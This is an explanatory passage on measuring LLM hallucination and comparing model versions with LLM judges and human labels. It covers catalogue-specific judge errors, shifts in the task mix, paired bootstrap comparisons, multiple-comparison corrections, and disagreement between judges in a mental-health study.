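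Deciding whether a title is in a catalogue was the hardest part of the study, because a film may have two titles and a toy may come in several sizes. Ravikumar compared several automated scorers with 201 human labels. On the labelled Amazon items, people judged 51% of recommendations to be hallucinated. A common text-matching rule, run over the whole catalogue, gave a rate of 6%, because it counted any short catalogue entry as a match if all its words appeared in the recommended title. Ravikumar chose an LLM judge instead because its overall rate was closest to the human one.

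That judge's errors also varied by catalogue, as the last row shows. Correcting each catalogue separately moved the Amazon rates to between 44.4% and 65.4% and left the order of the catalogues unchanged. Three of the four MovieLens rates fell below zero. The published figures imply that the judge made one mistake on 43 labelled films, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. The formula subtracted the resulting false-alarm rate of 2.5% from flagged shares of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%. Because that one label made the results meaningless, Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

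He is also cautious about ranking the models within a catalogue. Once he accounts for the human labels, the interval for Amazon as a whole runs from 41.5% to 60.7%, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst models there.

Changing the prompt affected some models much more than others. A version that referred to the catalogue cut Llama's rate on Yelp from 12.9% to 1.5%, but Claude's only from 14.4% to 8.9%. A company that tested the prompt on one model and then switched to the other would need to test it again.

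#### A change in the mix of tasks

When rates differ this much between tasks, a change in what users ask for can hide the effect of a new model. Suppose a shop uses GPT-OSS for recommendations, and 80% of requests are for films and 20% for toys. It then switches to Claude just before Christmas, when toys rise to 40% of requests. The hallucination rates below are Ravikumar's, and the mix of requests is invented.

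| | Films | Toys | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 80% films | 2.7% | 61.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude, 60% films | 1.2% | 50.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude, with the old mix | 1.2% | 50.6% | 11.1% |

Claude is better on both films and toys, but the shop's overall rate rises by almost half. Applying both models' rates to the same mix of tasks, as in the last row, shows the improvement. The shop can do this only if it recorded the task with each answer and labelled enough answers of each kind.

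### Comparing versions fairly

Running both versions on the same inputs avoids the problem of a changing mix of inputs and, as with the GPT-5 comparison, usually makes the estimated difference more precise. The scorer can help choose which pairs of answers people label by sorting the inputs into four groups: those where it flags both answers, only the old version's, only the new version's, or neither. People label both answers for a random sample of inputs from each group, and the evaluator weights each group's average difference by the group's size. The group with no flags still needs labels because it is usually by far the largest.

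Fiedler calculates the margin of error for such comparisons with a bootstrap, which draws inputs at random from the sample thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference each time. The bootstrap must keep the two answers to each input together to preserve the benefit of the pairing. It must also redraw the human-labelled examples to include the uncertainty about the judge.

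Comparing many cells produces false discoveries. Twelve cells make 66 possible pairs, so about three will differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the true rates are equal. An evaluator can require stronger evidence by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). With ten comparisons, the same observed difference then needs about twice as many labels to reach significance. Choosing two or three comparisons in advance needs fewer labels, and the other differences can be used only as suggestions for what to test next on new answers. Caution matters most in small cells, where a difference such as the 4 major errors against 1 in the clinical notes could easily be due to chance.

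Statistical significance also doesn't protect against a bad judge. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer simulated patients' questions about mental health, and used other language models to judge the answers. They collected 684,000 judgements, enough to make even small differences significant. In one comparison, OLMo's judgements showed that the answering model recommended seeing a doctor more often when the patient's message lacked detail. Qwen's judgements of the same answers showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant.

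The average Cohen's kappa between the judges was only 0.118 when they labelled what kind of care each answer recommended. Two of the judges agreed 98% of the time on whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, but their kappa was 0 because both labelled nearly every answer "no". Average counts of hallucinations and omissions also depended on which model answered and which one judged.

Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how often the judges agree. That would have exposed the contradiction between OLMo and Qwen, but it can't show which of them was right, and judges that agree may be making the same mistake. Liu and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against. A few hundred labels, covering answers where the judges agreed and answers where they disagreed, would have let them estimate each judge's error rates.
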